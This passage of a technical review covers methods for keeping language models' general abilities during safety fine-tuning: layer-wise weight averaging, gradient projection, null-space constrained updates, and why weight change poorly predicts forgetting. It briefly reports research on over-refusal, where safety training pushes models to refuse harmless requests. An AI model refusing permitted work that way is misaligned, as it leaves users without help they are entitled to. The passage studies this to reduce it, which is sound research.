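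Averaging helped more in some layers than in others. Lin and colleagues divided the model's 26 layers into three groups and averaged one group at a time. Averaging only the earliest layers improved both the reward and the old abilities, perhaps because both depend on the same basic representations of words. They therefore gave each group its own α, chosen to maximize the reward while keeping the mean α fixed. Using six or nine groups worked slightly less well than three, probably because the extra α values overfitted the reward.

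They also applied the method, with a mean α of 0.2, to two assistants with about 7 billion parameters that other developers had trained with DPO:

| Model | Wins against GPT-4 | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.1% | 37.5 | 66.3 | 36.6 |
| After averaging | 9.3% | 38.9 | 66.6 | 37.2 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.2 | 66.3 | 38.1 |
| After averaging | 11.5% | 42.5 | 66.4 | 38.7 |

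Every score rose, though none by more than 1.5 points.

Later results on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters are less favorable. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on safety data. Its score on StrongReject, a test of resistance to harmful requests, rose from 44.8 to 90.5, while its accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, fell from 3.3% to 0.8%. Averaging the old and new weights with a single ratio restored 57% of the lost accuracy but removed 52% of the safety gain. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 60% and 49%. Separate ratios for groups of layers might do better, but they would still limit change by layer rather than by behavior.

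### Updates that steer around old abilities

A developer can instead restrict the direction of an update and leave its size free. Sun and colleagues calculate reference gradients from small sets of ordinary examples, one set about helpfulness and one about truthfulness. They then remove from each safety update whatever lies along those gradients:

g′ = g − Σ (g · u_j) · u_j

Here g is the safety gradient, and the u_j are perpendicular unit vectors that span the reference gradients. SAVeR² removed only the part of a safety update that worked against reasoning. This method also removes any part that would lower the reference losses, so a very small step leaves those losses unchanged.

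After safety fine-tuning with this projection, Qwen2.5 7B scored 3.6% on SimpleQA, slightly above its original 3.3%. It scored 87.4 on StrongReject, only 3 points below ordinary fine-tuning. With LoRA, which had preserved reasoning well in earlier safety experiments, the model scored 0.7% on SimpleQA. The unprotected model's MMLU score fell by only 1.5 points, so it may have started declining obscure questions rather than forgotten the answers.

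The choice of reference data again determined what the model kept. The next table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B after safety training with DPO. HHH tests whether a model favors helpful, honest and harmless answers.

| Reference data | SimpleQA | HHH | StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 3.3 | 88.8 | 44.8 |
| None | 1.6 | 87.5 | 63.6 |
| Helpfulness | 1.9 | 88.7 | 72.8 |
| Truthfulness | 3.2 | 87.5 | 70.7 |
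| Both, as separate directions | 3.4 | 90.7 | 72.6 |

Truthfulness data protected factual answers but not HHH, and helpfulness data did roughly the reverse. The directions also became outdated. SimpleQA accuracy was 3.4% when the researchers recalculated them every five steps, 2.9% when they did so every ten steps, and 1.5% when they never did, which was no better than without protection.

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, protect each layer's response to ordinary text. Let W be a layer's weight matrix, and let the columns of K be the inputs that reach the layer while the model processes 1,000 examples of common sense, mathematics and code. If an update Δ satisfies ΔK = 0, then

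(W + Δ)K = WK

and the layer's output on those examples stays the same. Such updates lie in the *null space* of K. If ordinary text used only the first of two input directions, for example, training could change only the response to the second. Real text uses every direction at least slightly, so the method treats any direction below a threshold as unused.

The researchers trained two assistants by reinforcement learning on safety prompts alone. The share of harmful answers on HarmBench fell from 13.8% to 0.5% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 7.5% to 0.2% for Llama 3 8B. Scores on MMLU and school mathematics changed by less than a point, though Llama's win rate on an instruction-following test fell from 96.2% to 93.2%.

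They also compared the projection with a uniform KL penalty. GRPO without a penalty made the models safe but significantly reduced their general abilities. With β at 0.1, the models kept those abilities but lost much of the safety gain. The projection without a KL penalty did well on both safety and general ability. This is direct evidence that using one penalty strength can be a poor compromise. However, none of the tests measured calibration or refusals of harmless requests. Taking K from more examples preserved ability better but left less room for safety training.

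Niu and colleagues calculated their projection only once, but unlike the fixed gradients, it didn't go out of date. This is probably because the equation ΔK = 0 protects a layer's output however large Δ becomes, so the next layer keeps receiving the same inputs. A gradient gives the slope only at the current weights, and the slope changes as the weights change.

Springer and colleagues prove that an ordinary fine-tuning run can quickly harm safety even if it starts out almost perpendicular to the directions on which safety depends. If the loss curves in a certain way, the path bends toward those directions, and the distance moved along them grows with the square of the training time. KL divergence grows with the square of that distance, so early in training the harm to safety grows at least as fast as the fourth power of time. Doubling the training time would then multiply the minimum harm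 by 16.

Springer and colleagues conclude that fixed projections can't solve the problem, but their theorem concerns training without any projection. Removing the sensitive part of every update prevents movement along the original sensitive directions, so the remaining danger is that those directions change. The outdated gradients in Sun and colleagues' experiment suggest that this danger is real. Springer and colleagues did not measure the fourth-power growth.

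### Do behaviors have their own weights?

Safety seems to depend on a few directions in a model's weights. Springer and colleagues estimated Fisher information from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions dominated in every layer. They then fine-tuned two small assistants on several datasets and measured how much the weight updates overlapped with these directions. With full fine-tuning, updates from bad medical advice and risky financial advice overlapped about as much as updates from openly harmful data, while updates from ordinary tasks mostly overlapped much less. With LoRA, the overlap was not clearly related to how harmful the data was.

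But even one direction can involve every weight in a layer. Because EWC scores weights one at a time, it may miss a separation that a projection could use.

How separate the behaviors are also depends on the training method. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) compared the directions of safety updates with the main directions of the original weights, on a scale where zero means perpendicular. LoRA updates usually scored below 0.1, and full fine-tuning updates generally scored above 0.4. Although LoRA changed the weights more, it had less effect on the model's internal response to harmless prompts.

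Honesty and refusal are harder to separate. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) reports that training a model to be more truthful also weakened its refusals. Some attention heads contributed to both hallucination and refusal, and the training reduced the activity of heads that supported refusal. The proposal would leave honesty norms and refusal equally free to change, but a developer who trains for honesty may need to protect refusal at the same time.

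Justified and mistaken refusals depend on some of the same weights. According to *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), the updates that teach a model to refuse harmful requests are concentrated in a few directions, and these directions also push it toward refusing harmless ones. The paper proposes removing those directions from the updates for harmless prompts that the model tends to refuse.

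### Why weight change is a poor guide to forgetting

In the image experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, large changes in the weights sometimes caused no forgetting, and forgetting sometimes followed small ones.

Different weights can compute the same thing. In many networks, doubling every weight into a unit and halving every weight out of it leaves the output unchanged. The effect of a weight change also depends on its direction. The models that Niu and colleagues trained with their projection moved further in weight space than those trained with ordinary GRPO, but they kept their general abilities.

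Parameter changes weighted by their Fisher information on the old task also predicted forgetting much less well than KL divergence on the new task did. The weighting should deal with both problems, since the result approximates KL divergence on the old task. But training had probably moved the parameters too far for the approximation to hold, and a diagonal estimate would also miss how parameters combine.

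Counting the weights that changed can also be misleading, because rounding can erase small updates. Other researchers had reported that reinforcement learning alters only a small part of a network, which might suggest that new behaviors occupy separate weights. Shenfeld and colleagues found the same pattern in their own runs, but it arose because they had stored the weights in a format in which the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so many small updates were lost. When they used a more precise format, the models performed equally well and the changes were no longer confined to a few weights.
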